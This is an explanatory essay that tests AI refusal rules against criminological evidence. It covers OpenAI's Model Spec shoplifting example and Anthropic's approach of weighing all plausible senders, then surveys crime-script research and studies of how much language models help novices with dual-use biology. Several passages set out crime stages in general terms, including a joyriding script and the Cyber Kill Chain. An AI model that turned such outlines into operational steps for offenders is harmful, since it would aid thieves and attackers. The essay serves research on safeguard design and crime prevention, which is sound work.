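# Does defensive security advice teach people how to offend? Criminological evidence and AI refusal rules

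## What is a purpose-based refusal rule?

Under a purpose-based refusal rule, an AI model answers or refuses a question according to what the user seems to want the answer for. Companies that build chatbots train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with violence or crime, and some publish documents that set out what the chatbots should refuse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. Purpose-based rules matter most for dual-use questions, whose answers can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, a householder and a burglar could both use an answer about how burglars choose houses.

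Two requests about shoplifting in the Model Spec illustrate the practice. They first appeared in May 2024, in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). One user asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting, and the ideal response is a one-line refusal. Another user, who claims to run a small shop, asks which popular shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal response is then a list of common methods, and a one-line refusal is wrong. Both requests concern the same subject and, to a fair extent, the same information, so the different responses depend on the second user's claim to run a shop.

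In the same announcement, OpenAI conceded that a thief could use deterrence tips as shoplifting tips. It attributed this to the nature of knowledge and classed it as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". Such misuse is handled under the usage policies, the terms that come with an account, and OpenAI can act against the account of someone who breaks them. The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, keeps that arrangement. The company monitors use and may cut off people who break the rules.

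That works fairly well for abuses that pass through the service itself, such as spam, but poorly for shoplifting. The theft happens in a shop, and the chat log contains only a polite question from someone who claimed to own one, so it is hard to see what would trigger enforcement. Preventing misuse therefore depends mostly on the model's initial decision about whether to answer and how fully.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

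In the May 2024 draft, the shoplifting pair illustrated a rule headed "Comply with applicable laws". This was an odd place for it. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that explaining in general terms how to do something illegal is, by default, protected speech in the United States. He understood why OpenAI would not want to give shoplifting tips, but he did not think the law was the reason.

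By the October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec, the pair had moved to "Assume best intentions", a section about reading ambiguous requests charitably (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI admits a little more frankly there that the situation is not ideal, and argues that it would be impractical to withhold all knowledge that could be misused. The 2024 sample answer was only an opening line ending in a colon, while the 2025 version includes a note that the list of methods should come without detailed instructions for carrying them out.

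The note about detail matters more than its length suggests. An honest shopkeeper now gets a trimmed answer, and a thief who poses as a shopkeeper gets the same trimmed answer. The model still decides by purpose whether to answer at all, but a limit on content now applies to whatever it gives. (OpenAI's later term for an answer that helps as far as a safety policy allows is a safe completion.)

The Spec states this limit more fully in another rule, "Don't provide information hazards." The May 2024 announcement already listed that rule, and the October 2025 version of the Spec explains what it covers. The model should not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could hurt people or property. Where information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should stay neutral and factual and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights.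 In OpenAI's example, methamphetamine, the model may give a general overview of the drug and its dangers but not a precise recipe, even for an educational or historical reason. The shopkeeper's stated purpose can therefore affect the answer only below a certain level of detail.

A further rule, against facilitating illicit behaviour, depends almost entirely on the user's purpose. Once a user reveals illicit intent, the model should refuse, even if it would have given the same information in another context. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of a given radius. The model should calculate it and add a short caution if the user shows no sign of wanting to build the bomb, but decline if the user wants help building it. Refusing can't keep the formula from anyone, since any textbook has it. OpenAI's stated reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the behaviour.

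This argument is about complicity, so evidence on crime rates has little bearing on it. A seller can refuse rope to a man who has just said he plans a murder, even if the man could buy it elsewhere. But the argument applies only to people who state their intent. It cannot explain why an apparently honest shopkeeper should get a list with the details removed. To justify that, OpenAI needs a claim about harm, which can be tested.

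OpenAI also tells the model never to ask users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. When intent is unclear, the model should typically assume the best and comply unless another rule prevents it. The purpose-based rule therefore affects users who volunteer a bad purpose, while those who keep it to themselves get the benefit of the doubt.

The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five underlying values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts. He found the red-line principles unchanged, the chain of command (the order in which instructions override one another) fundamentally unchanged, and the whole practically similar to the previous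 version.

Two of the revisions are relevant to purpose. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. A model with access to months of a user's questions about stock and staff rotas has more evidence of their purpose than one sentence about a shop would provide. The article also reports that OpenAI describes minimizing harm as including the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This is in tension with the older view that misuse is the human's responsibility, because OpenAI foresaw in 2024 that deterrence tips could be misused.

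All these texts describe intended behavior. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that its production models do not yet fully match it. The shoplifting pair is therefore evidence of what OpenAI wants, but a given model may well behave differently.

### Purpose, content and access

It helps to separate three kinds of rule, because real policies mix them.

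- Under a purpose-based rule, the user's stated or apparent aim settles whether the model answers. A hardware shop assistant follows one when she sells bolt cutters to a customer who has lost a padlock key and refuses a customer who mentions a neighbour's bicycle.
- Under a content-based rule, what the answer would contain settles the matter, whatever the user's aim. A newspaper editor who reports a burglary but leaves out how the thieves got past the alarm leaves it out for every reader.
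- Under an access-based rule, the question is who the provider has verified the user to be. A pharmacist hands over a controlled medicine against a prescription, and a good story does not replace the prescription.

AI companies have begun to use access-based rules in computer security. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two tiers of Daybreak, both limited to approved defenders, for finding and fixing security flaws in explicitly authorised work. Verifying users takes effort on both sides, and nobody has proposed it for shopkeepers.

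The kinds of rule conflict in some of the October 2025 Spec's cases. In one, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the forgery and offer other help with the claim, because a permissible goal doesn't make the forgery permissible. In another, a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI wants the model to give general arguments rather than tailored persuasion, because otherwise anyone could evade the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. People asking about shoplifting could also pretend, but OpenAI tolerates that risk, presumably because it thinks a list of shoplifting methods does less damage than tailored persuasion.

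Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, starts from the problem that people can lie about their reasons for asking. Its constitution, a January 2026 document describing how Claude should think and behave, suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be the best policy for the whole group. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage. A stated reason still counts because it changes the likely mix of senders. Shopkeepers send the shopkeeper's message more often than thieves do, although a thief could send it too.

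Anthropic does not put this as a formula, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let p be the share of senders who would misuse the answer, B the benefit to each honest sender, and H the extra harm each misuser does because of the answer. Answering is the better policy when

(1 − p) × B > p × H.

If one sender in fifty is a thief, answering does more good than harm as long as the extra harm a thief does with the list (H) is less than 49 times the good it does an honest shopkeeper (B). Purpose-based and access-based rules both lower p, the chance that a person who gets an answer is a thief. Access-based rules lower it further, but they also turn away honest people without papers. A limit on detail lowers H and probably B. H counts only marginal uplift, which is how much the answer raises a misuser's chance of success above what their next best source would give. If the thief could have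 found the list in five minutes anyway, H is close to zero and p hardly matters.

### Where criminology comes in

Criminologists have long had to handle dual-use knowledge of this sort. Situational crime prevention is the practice of reducing crime by making specific offences harder, riskier or less rewarding, without trying to reform offenders. Ronald Clarke and colleagues at the British Home Office developed it from the 1970s on. In a shop it might mean locked cabinets for expensive goods (harder), tags that set off an alarm at the door (riskier), or tags that spill ink on a stolen coat (less rewarding). Choosing among these requires knowing how thieves work, and researchers sometimes set that knowledge out as a crime script, a step-by-step account of how offenders carry out a type of crime. Much of the practical advice is public. The US Justice Department's COPS Office publishes a series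 of guides for police of any rank on preventing specific crime problems. A leaflet from the City of Florissant, in Missouri, roughly answers the shopkeeper's question in a section on the common methods of shoplifters.

### Four assumptions

Leaving complicity aside, a rule like the one in the shoplifting pair prevents crime only if four assumptions about offenders, advice and models are true, and each needs testing.

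1. Defensive answers reveal less than offensive ones. If the shopkeeper's list already contains what a thief needs, refusing the thief's version of the question achieves little beyond teaching him to rephrase it. OpenAI's note about leaving out instructions implies that a gap between the two answers exists, or that a model can make one. Whether advice stays useful to the defender once the detail has gone is a separate matter.

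2. Missing knowledge holds offenders back. An answer can add to crime only where ignorance of the method was the obstacle, as opposed to nerve, opportunity, equipment or desire. For shoplifting this looks doubtful on its face. For offences that take technical skill it is more plausible, and there is no reason to expect one verdict for all crimes.

3. A refused user does not simply go elsewhere. Elsewhere could be a search engine, a city leaflet, another company's model, or the same model with a new first sentence. OpenAI already reasons this way in one corner of the Spec. OpenAI lets its models translate or reformat some restricted material that users supply themselves, on the ground that people who already have it gain very little. Carried through consistently, the same thought would loosen many refusals of questions that a public leaflet answers.

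4. A model can recognise defenders. OpenAI itself writes that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, intent or downstream use. A claim to own a shop takes a few seconds to type. Mistakes also run in the other direction, since a real shopkeeper who asks bluntly how people steal from shops may sound like a thief and get nothing.

The four assumptions are not equally important. If ignorance does not hold offenders back, or if a refused user can find the same answer elsewhere within minutes, the refusal prevents nothing, however well the model tells people apart. If ignorance does matter and other sources are poor, one of the remaining two assumptions may be enough. When defensive answers reveal less than offensive ones, a model can believe a thief who poses as a shopkeeper without doing much harm, because the thief learns little. When they reveal just as much, the rule works only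 if the model can detect the lie.

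## What does a crime script contain?

Derek Cornish introduced crime scripts to criminology in 1994, in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, so that people planning prevention could look for a way to block each step of a crime. He argued that successful situational measures tended to rest on good knowledge of how offenders worked, but that for many crimes this knowledge was fragmentary. People designing measures therefore concentrated on the stage that looked most promising, often the offender's choice of target. Police knowledge was also patchy, with officers who were trying to trace stolen cars paying close attention to how thieves disguised the cars and less to what might have prevented the thefts.

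### Scenes, roles and levels

Cornish took the idea of a script from cognitive science. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who were trying to get computers to understand stories, suggested that people store knowledge of routine events as scripts. In their favourite example, a restaurant customer enters, waits for a seat, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. Someone who knows this script can cope with a restaurant they have never visited.

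The early steps in a script make the later ones possible. A restaurant customer, for example, has to get a table before ordering. This is useful for prevention because a measure that stops an early step also stops the steps that depend on it.

A crime script has scenes, which are the stages of the action, as well as roles (offender, victim, bystander, perhaps an accomplice), props such as tools or a getaway car, and locations. Cornish proposed a general sequence of scenes that should fit most crimes. The offender prepares, often somewhere else, then enters the setting and waits for the right conditions or creates them. The offender then takes the steps that lead up to the main act, carries it out, deals with the aftermath and leaves.

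Researchers can use this sequence as a form to fill in. In an interview, a car thief may talk at length about getting into the car and never mention what he did beforehand. The researcher will see that the row for preparation is empty and ask about it.

Scripts also vary in generality. The restaurant script covers restaurants in general, but a fast-food restaurant has its own version, in which the customer usually pays before eating. Schank and Abelson called such a version a track, and Cornish used the same word for the most specific level of a crime script. In his example, the broadest level is theft of property, followed by robbery, then robbery from a person, and finally the track, mugging on the subway.

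Unlike a restaurant customer, whom the waiters want to succeed, an offender has to deal with victims and guards who want him to fail. An experienced offender's script therefore includes alternatives for when something goes wrong, and Cornish thought that offenders extend their scripts mainly by adding ways around obstacles. He also thought that practice makes crimes look simpler and more impulsive than they are, because practised offenders work quickly and onlookers see little of the preparation.

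### The joyriding table

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 35*, part of a manual for police crime analysts, contains a simplified version of Cornish's script for joyriding (taking a car to drive around in and then abandoning it). The script has seven stages, each with one or more preventive measures.

- Preparation: the offender gets tools, some as ordinary as a screwdriver, and finds a companion. The suggested measure is to control sales of more specialised equipment, such as duplicate keys. (Controlling screwdrivers would be hopeless.)
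- Entering the setting: he goes into a parking lot. Barriers, attendants and a small number of entrances make this harder to do unnoticed.
- Enabling conditions: he hangs about without attracting attention. Cameras and regular patrols make hanging about riskier.
- Selecting a target: he passes over cars with alarms and picks a suitable one. Because he is looking for signs of protection, the measure is protection that he can see, fitted to the cars most likely to tempt him.
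- Completing the theft: he gets into the car, defeats the ignition lock and starts the engine. This stage has four measures, more than any other: cameras, clearer views across the lot, an alarm that alerts security staff, and an immobiliser, which keeps the engine from starting without the proper key.
- Exiting the setting: he drives out. An attendant or a barrier at the exit offers another chance to stop him.
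- Aftermath: he drives around, dumps the car on waste ground and may set fire to it. A tracking system can locate the car, and police can watch the places where stolen cars turn up. Some areas also run curfew programmes, in which owners agree that police may stop their car if it is out late at night.

An intervention point is a step at which a measure can interrupt the crime. Most people picture only the fifth stage of a car theft, so the script shows them more places to intervene. Cornish noted that the criminal law already works similarly. People can be charged with conspiracy or "going equipped" (carrying tools for a theft) in the early scenes, before they have taken anything.

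The measures differ a good deal in how much knowledge of the thief's method they require. A barrier at the exit requires almost none, since anyone can see that a stolen car has to leave the lot. Visible protection depends on knowing that thieves avoid alarmed cars. To design an immobiliser, an engineer has to understand in some detail how a thief starts a car without the key. The published table serves all three purposes only up to a point. It names the tools and actions in a few words and doesn't explain how to use them, which is enough for a parking lot manager but not for the engineer. (How much a thief could work out from the column of measures is a separate problem.)

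The same manual applies step-by-step analysis to crowd disturbances, where the knowledge involved is even less dangerous. Tamara Madensen, then a graduate student at the University of Cincinnati, added the planning of a gathering and the preparations for it to an existing account of how crowds assemble and disperse. At the planning stage, police can warn people against hosting large drinking parties. Before anyone arrives, they can clear away flammable rubbish.

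### Why prevention has to be specific

Cornish held that situational prevention requires a focus on a specific crime and familiarity with how offenders carry it out. The category has to be much narrower than "car theft". Joyriders want a car for an evening, while professional thieves may want to disguise it and sell it, known in Britain as ringing. Watching waste ground where joyriders dump cars may catch them, but it is little use against ringers, who don't intend to dump the car. Situational prevention doesn't try to change the offender's motive, but the designer of a measure still has to know what the motive is.

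Even joyriding may be too broad. Some joyriders take whatever will get them home and others look for fast cars to show off in, so the vehicles at risk differ. Cornish warned against grouping crimes together because they share one or two features, particularly when the grouping comes from armchair speculation. He did allow that different crimes can share a scene, such as breaking into a building, and that one measure might then reduce several of them. But he regarded such wider gains as windfalls, hard to produce on purpose. (Criminologists call a fall in crime beyond the places or targets that a measure was meant to protect a diffusion of benefits.)

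Cornish conceded a large exception to the second requirement. He wrote that detailed accounts of how offenders commit a crime are often unavailable and often unnecessary. Restricting access to a place or hardening a target "often provides all that is required for satisfactory crime prevention". He added that situational studies had often succeeded without much reference to theories of offenders' decisions.

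Even with this exception, prevention has to be specific. A shopkeeper who moves razor blades behind the counter has to know that people steal them, from which shelf and perhaps at what time of day, but not how they get them past the till. Much of the specific information that prevention needs is about targets, places and motives, and a defender can often have it without a full account of technique.

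Technique matters more when simple barriers have failed or cost too much, and when a crime is spread over several people and places. The scenes in ringing, for example, include the theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal of the car, and a locked parking lot affects only the theft. Cornish's argument for full scripts was mostly about cases like this, where a designer has dozens of possible measures and needs to see where each would fit.

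### How many scripts does one crime have?

Offenders can carry out the same scene in different ways. Cornish illustrated this with the "script permutator", a row of cubes that turn independently. Each cube is a scene, and each face is a way of carrying it out. With five scenes in ringing and only two methods for each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 routes from theft to sale. Cornish expected only a few to work well enough to become routine.

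Paul Ekblom and Martin Gill, who re-examined the concept in 2015, calculated that a script with ten decision points and three options at each has 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, variants. They doubted whether something with so many versions is a script at all, rather than improvisation. They also found Cornish's general sequence awkward to use, because sorting actions into the standard stages could take more work than analysing what the offender did.

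This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to write down the complete method of a crime, but less so for prevention. Cornish advised analysts to concentrate on stable, effective methods, and expected that measures against those would also hinder clumsier offenders. A well-placed measure also works against many variants at once. For example, if a parking lot's only exit has a guarded barrier, it matters little how a thief started the engine. Such measures are weaker where offenders can easily switch to a method that avoids them.

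Ekblom and Gill also distinguished competence, the ability to carry out a procedure, from performance, what someone does with that ability on a particular occasion. Written procedures rely heavily on competence the reader already has; otherwise the manual for the simplest task would be the size of an encyclopedia. Cornish made a related point using a theory from psychology, in which people turn "knowing that" into "knowing how" through practice. A script supplies "knowing that", which may be little help to a beginner, but the order of the steps could be what someone who already has the skills still needs.

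### Where the information comes from

Cornish recommended that researchers ask offenders to describe a specific occasion in their own words, then probe for what was missing. Failed and abandoned attempts deserve particular attention because they show where the crime is easily disrupted. He admitted that this approach is somewhat circular, since an interviewer must already know a lot about a crime to ask good questions about it.

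In practice researchers use whatever records they can get. For a doctoral thesis at University College London, *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, Hashem Dehghanniri reviewed work published between 1994 and 2016 and found 100 original scripts in 61 publications. Online fraud and related computer crime was the largest category, with 20 scripts, ahead of other fraud with 14 and theft with 13. The sources included court records, police reports, surveys, and interviews with experts and victims. One script, on credit card fraud, came from tutorials that fraudsters had posted online, which already laid out much of the script.

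Each kind of source leaves something out. Court files cover only people who got caught, offenders in interviews may boast or forget, and victims see only part of the crime. Lwin Tun and Birks (2023), in *Supporting crime script analyses of scams with natural language processing*, give a hypothetical script for an online purchase scam, told largely from the victim's side. The victim finds a cheap phone on sale, contacts the seller, transfers the money and waits for a delivery that never comes. This is enough detail to warn shoppers, but it doesn't include how the scammer got a bank account to receive the money, which is probably what a bank would most like to know.

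### How reliable scripts are

Most of the scripts in Dehghanniri's review were written by intuition, without following a recognised procedure. Eleven of the 61 publications gave no information about their data, and none described its method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Dehghanniri also found no attempt in more than two decades to test empirically what scripting contributes. The review could cover only published scripts, and some writers may have held theirs back for fear of helping offenders.

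To test how much a script depends on its writer, Dehghanniri gave 21 Dutch students a short training session and asked each to write a script of an armed robbery in a shop. They worked from a 33-second security video that looped for 15 minutes as they wrote. All the scripts had some information about the key stages, but they varied widely in completeness. The students were beginners working from silent footage, so professional analysts with full case files might agree more closely. But describing one robbery that everyone has watched is much easier than describing a whole type of crime.

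A second experiment, on the theft of a bank card, tested whether writers produce a different script when they know how it will be used. Writers who knew the purpose tended to include the details they thought relevant to it and leave out others. This suggests that there is no single neutral account of a crime that every reader needs in full. However, all the purposes in the experiment served security, so it did not compare a defender's script with an offender's.

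Other researchers have similar doubts about the method. Madarie, Weulen Kranenbarg and de Poot (2024), in *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting*, found that few scripts of computer crime use Cornish's nine standard categories and that some use only three. Writers also disagree on whether to call the parts stages, phases, scenes or steps. Online crime blurs Cornish's distinction between props and locations, because a fraudster can use the messaging app Telegram both as a tool and as a place to meet partners.

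Some crimes may be inherently hard to script. Henriksen and Keatley (2026), in *Beyond the data set*, applied crime scripts and a statistical method for analysing sequences to 48 closed cases in which someone had abducted and killed a child. Neither method worked well on events that were chaotic and interrupted. Scripts suit crimes that many people commit in much the same way, but these killings are rare and differ from one another.

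An incomplete script can still be useful, since one workable intervention point may be enough. The lack of testing is a bigger problem for the argument that defenders need detailed knowledge of offending. Scripts are popular, and they plausibly help people think of measures they would otherwise miss, but nobody in the period Dehghanniri reviewed had shown that a detailed script leads to better prevention than a rough one.

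### Standard diagrams and language models

Some researchers have recently tried to make scripts more consistent. Madarie and colleagues propose drawing them with the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of diagrams that software engineers use. One diagram would show the sequence of actions, including simultaneous ones, and another would show the people and things involved and how they relate. *De fundamenten van crime scripting* (Madarie, Klerks and Snaphaan, 2024) gives Dutch readers a step-by-step plan for writing a script. Common formats would make scripts easier to compare, but scripts that use them could still include wrong guesses.

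Other researchers use computers to analyse more material than an analyst could read. Lwin Tun and Birks grouped victims' stories from Scam Alert, a public website in Singapore, by the similarity of the scams described. They then picked out terms that were common in one group but rare elsewhere, and used these to work out a likely order of events. In their case study of scammers who impersonated the High Court, they combined many partial accounts into a plausible common sequence.

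Court decisions are another large source of material for crime scripts. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, tested ways to extract the description of the offence from Slovak verdicts. A language model and a carefully built set of text-matching rules each agreed with human annotators in about 90% of cases, compared with 34.5% for a simpler set of rules. Someone still has to turn the extracted descriptions into the steps of a script.

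*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a crime script as training data. The researchers started with 571 Korean phone scams in which callers pretended to be prosecutors. They labelled the purpose of the scammers' statements and checked which purposes followed one another more often than chance, to separate routine from improvisation. They then trained small language models to recognise a scam, predict the scammer's next statement and explain its aim. The best model classified 98% of conversations correctly, against 90% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The innocent conversations all followed one scenario, a real police officer issuing a summons, so the 98% figure may not hold for ordinary calls.

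Kim and colleagues also played a simulated scam to 98 people. When the caller asked for financial information, listeners who had received running predictions rated their suspicion at 6.27 on average, compared with 6.00 for those who got a single warning and 5.23 for those without help. Most of the gain at that stage therefore seems to come from being warned at all, rather than from the detailed script. The script also produced a more obviously dual-use tool than a warning, because a model that can predict a scammer's next line can also write lines for scammers to use.

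### Attack models in computer security

Computer security has its own versions of the crime script. In 2011 researchers at Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, published the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs software, sets up a channel for remote control and finally carries out the intended action, such as stealing data. The researchers paired the stages with possible defences in a grid, much as Cornish had done for stolen cars. Like him, they concluded that a defender can stop an attack by blocking any one stage.

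MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is closer to the script permutator. It groups attackers' techniques by immediate aim, such as gaining entry to a network or stealing data, and lists several under each aim without imposing a fixed order. The entry for a technique commonly includes ways to detect or limit it. Kim and colleagues drew on both Cornish and ATT&CK to label the phone scams.

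Security researchers have also begun to use crime scripts. *Describing attacks with crime script analysis*, from the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, recommends them as a complement to ATT&CK for readers without technical training. Its example is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals use email to trick a company into sending them money. A script in everyday language can show the finance staff who approve payments where to intervene, without the technical detail that a network engineer would look up in ATT&CK. It can also show where AI might save the attacker work.

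## How much of the method does prevention advice reveal?

People who design preventive measures often start from a crime script, but their advice doesn't necessarily give readers that script. A locksmith has to know how thieves open the old lock to design a better one, while the customer gets only the new lock and its key. How much of the designer's knowledge reaches the reader depends on the kind of advice.

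### Four kinds of advice

The simplest kind of prevention advice just names a measure, such as "fit an immobiliser". It reveals that some thieves start cars without the key, which is common knowledge, but not how they do it. A would-be thief still lacks the tools, the technique and the practice. Cornish thought that hardening a target often works without a detailed account of the crime, and advice written without such an account can't reveal it.

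Even so, a warning that describes no method can help offenders indirectly. Cornish repeats Paul Ekblom's observation about posters that warned subway passengers against pickpockets. Thieves watched for passengers who checked their wallets as they read the posters, and the checking presumably showed where the wallets were. Chatbot warnings are unlikely to help thieves this way, because the thief has to be standing near the reader.

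A list of warning signs reveals more, because a reader can sometimes work out from a sign which step of the crime caused it. The list of shoplifting methods in OpenAI's Model Spec is roughly such a list. Experienced thieves already know the methods, so they would mainly learn which behaviour staff watch for. A beginner might pick up an idea or two, though many of the signs, such as a heavy coat in August, are obvious to anyone who has thought about it.

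Official bodies publish such lists for much more serious crimes. The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), an article for American police, names several everyday signs that can reveal a bomb-making flat. A terrorist who read it could hide those signs more carefully, but would still lack nearly everything needed to build a bomb.

An assessment of one site's weaknesses may contain no new general knowledge. Everybody knows that an unlocked loading door lets people in, but the assessment may also reveal which door is left unlocked and on which evenings. An offender who obtains those details can skip the scouting and may need little else for a simple theft. The risk therefore depends heavily on who receives the assessment. Hutchings and Holt (2018), in *Interviewing Cybercrime Offenders*, describe a researcher who received a list of possible weak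 points in their own university's computer systems from a potential interviewee. The university's security team spent a weekend fixing them, which seems to have been the worst consequence. The outcome might have been worse if the interviewee had posted the list on a hacking forum.

A chatbot usually has little information about a particular shop beyond what the user provides, which limits what it can reveal. But users can provide a lot, such as a floor plan and a staff rota. A burglar who has obtained both can ask for the same assessment as the owner could.

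In a simulated attack, someone tries to commit the crime with the owner's permission. For example, a store manager might ask a colleague from another branch to try to walk out with a coat. A full record of the attempt shows what the tester did, in order, and which precautions made no difference. An offender who reads it needs only the skill to repeat the attempt before the owner fixes the problem. The result wasn't obvious beforehand, or there would have been little point in running the test. However, most of the staff can benefit from the test without reading the full record. They may need to know only that the alarm at one exit is faulty.

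A chatbot can't attempt a burglary itself, so if a shopkeeper asks it to simulate one to help her prepare, it can only write a plan from the burglar's point of view. The plan is less reliable than the record of a real attempt because nobody has tested it, but the defensive answer is still the same text that a burglar would ask for.

The assumption that defensive answers reveal less than offensive ones is therefore sound for advice that only names a protective measure and fairly sound for warning signs, but it is weak for site assessments and false for simulated attacks. A purpose-based rule that treats all four as "prevention" does not account for most of the difference in risk between them.

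### Knowing that and knowing how

Even a complete description of a crime may not enable a reader to commit it, just as a beginner driver can recite the order of clutch, gear and accelerator and still stall the car. Cornish's distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how" is based on a theory by the psychologist John Anderson, which describes how practice turns facts learned from a book or another person into many small units of skill, each of which carries out one step. Units that regularly occur together then merge into larger ones, until the learner can carry out the whole sequence without much thought.

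Anderson's theory also implies that experts may write poor manuals, because people may find it harder to recall the facts they started from once a skill has become automatic. Beginners tend to have thin scripts, and a list of steps supplies few of the alternatives that experienced offenders keep ready. But Cornish noted that offenders learn from procedures they pass on to one another as well as from practice, so a description can at least get somebody started.

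Michael Kenney (2010) applied a similar distinction to terrorism in *Beyond the Internet*. He used the Greek word *techne* for abstract technical knowledge, which people can write down in explicit steps, and *mētis* for practical knowledge, which comes from experience and often works only in a particular place. He argued that the internet helped terrorists share *techne* but not *mētis*, and that this limited its value for planning attacks.

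Kenney spent five months on fieldwork in Britain and Spain, interviewing militants as well as dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts. In the National Institute of Justice article, he contrasts the doctors behind the failed 2007 car bombings in London and Glasgow with the less educated men who carried out the deadly 2005 London bombings. He also discusses two September 11 hijackers who were originally meant to be pilots. Both had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but they struggled to rent an apartment in California, let alone learn English and qualify as pilots. Al-Qaida replaced them as pilots with men who had lived in Germany for years.

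Kenney also argues that militants need practice to become competent, but practice exposes them to the police. Some trainers therefore let students handle live weapons only on the last day of a course, which helps keep the training secret but gives the students little practice. Written instructions can't remove this dilemma, however detailed they are.

These cases illustrate the distinction well, but they don't show how much a lack of practice reduces terrorism. The two groups differed in many other ways, and two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan. Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the importance of unwritten know-how in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses. His case shows that a lack of such know-how doesn't stop everyone, but we can't tell from it how often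 people are stopped, because those who are seldom make the news.

The argument also applies unevenly to ordinary crime. A pickpocket needs a manual skill that can't be learned from reading. Shoplifting often takes little skill, and a beginner can practise without special equipment or a training camp. Lack of know-how is a stronger barrier where practice is expensive, slow and conspicuous.

### What if the manual can answer questions?

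Kenney was writing about documents and websites, which can't identify a reader's mistakes. An AI model can often identify them if the user describes the problem or uploads a photograph. Researchers have tested how much this helps beginners, including in biology, where the concern is that someone might make a dangerous virus.

AI helps a great deal with questions that people can answer at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems on paper and on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

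Laboratory work turned out differently. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All had access to a laboratory and the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught them the tasks, which together modelled producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

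The trial could easily have missed a real effect, so its result supports Kenney less strongly than it appears to. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but few participants in either group succeeded. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

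People with AI also got further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. On one task that depends on careful handling, they succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes these results as signs of modest help, including with tasks that involve unwritten skill. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone do a task may teach manual technique better than reading about it.

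Some participants failed because they used the wrong materials or method, not because of poor lab technique. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues reported a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* For one task, the original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore perhaps 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

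The 41% may be too high for beginners in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But bad advice clearly accounts for some of what looked like missing skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and the researchers expect a larger effect in future trials.

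Which skills a person lacks also matters. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak distinguish three kinds of unwritten knowledge: expert judgment that people could write down but usually don't, manual skill, and knowledge spread across a team. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They conclude that security planners shouldn't rely on inexperience to prevent a harmful act that needs only the basic skills.

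A model that corrects mistakes should help most with the unwritten judgment. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) is a tutoring study whose title states its main claim. The researchers used language models to put experts' unspoken knowledge into words, then gave different versions of the resulting guidelines to novice tutors, who had to respond to students' mistakes. The study fits Anderson's theory, in which experts lose easy access to what they once learned. However, tutoring is mostly verbal, so guidelines may transfer better there than in a manual trade.

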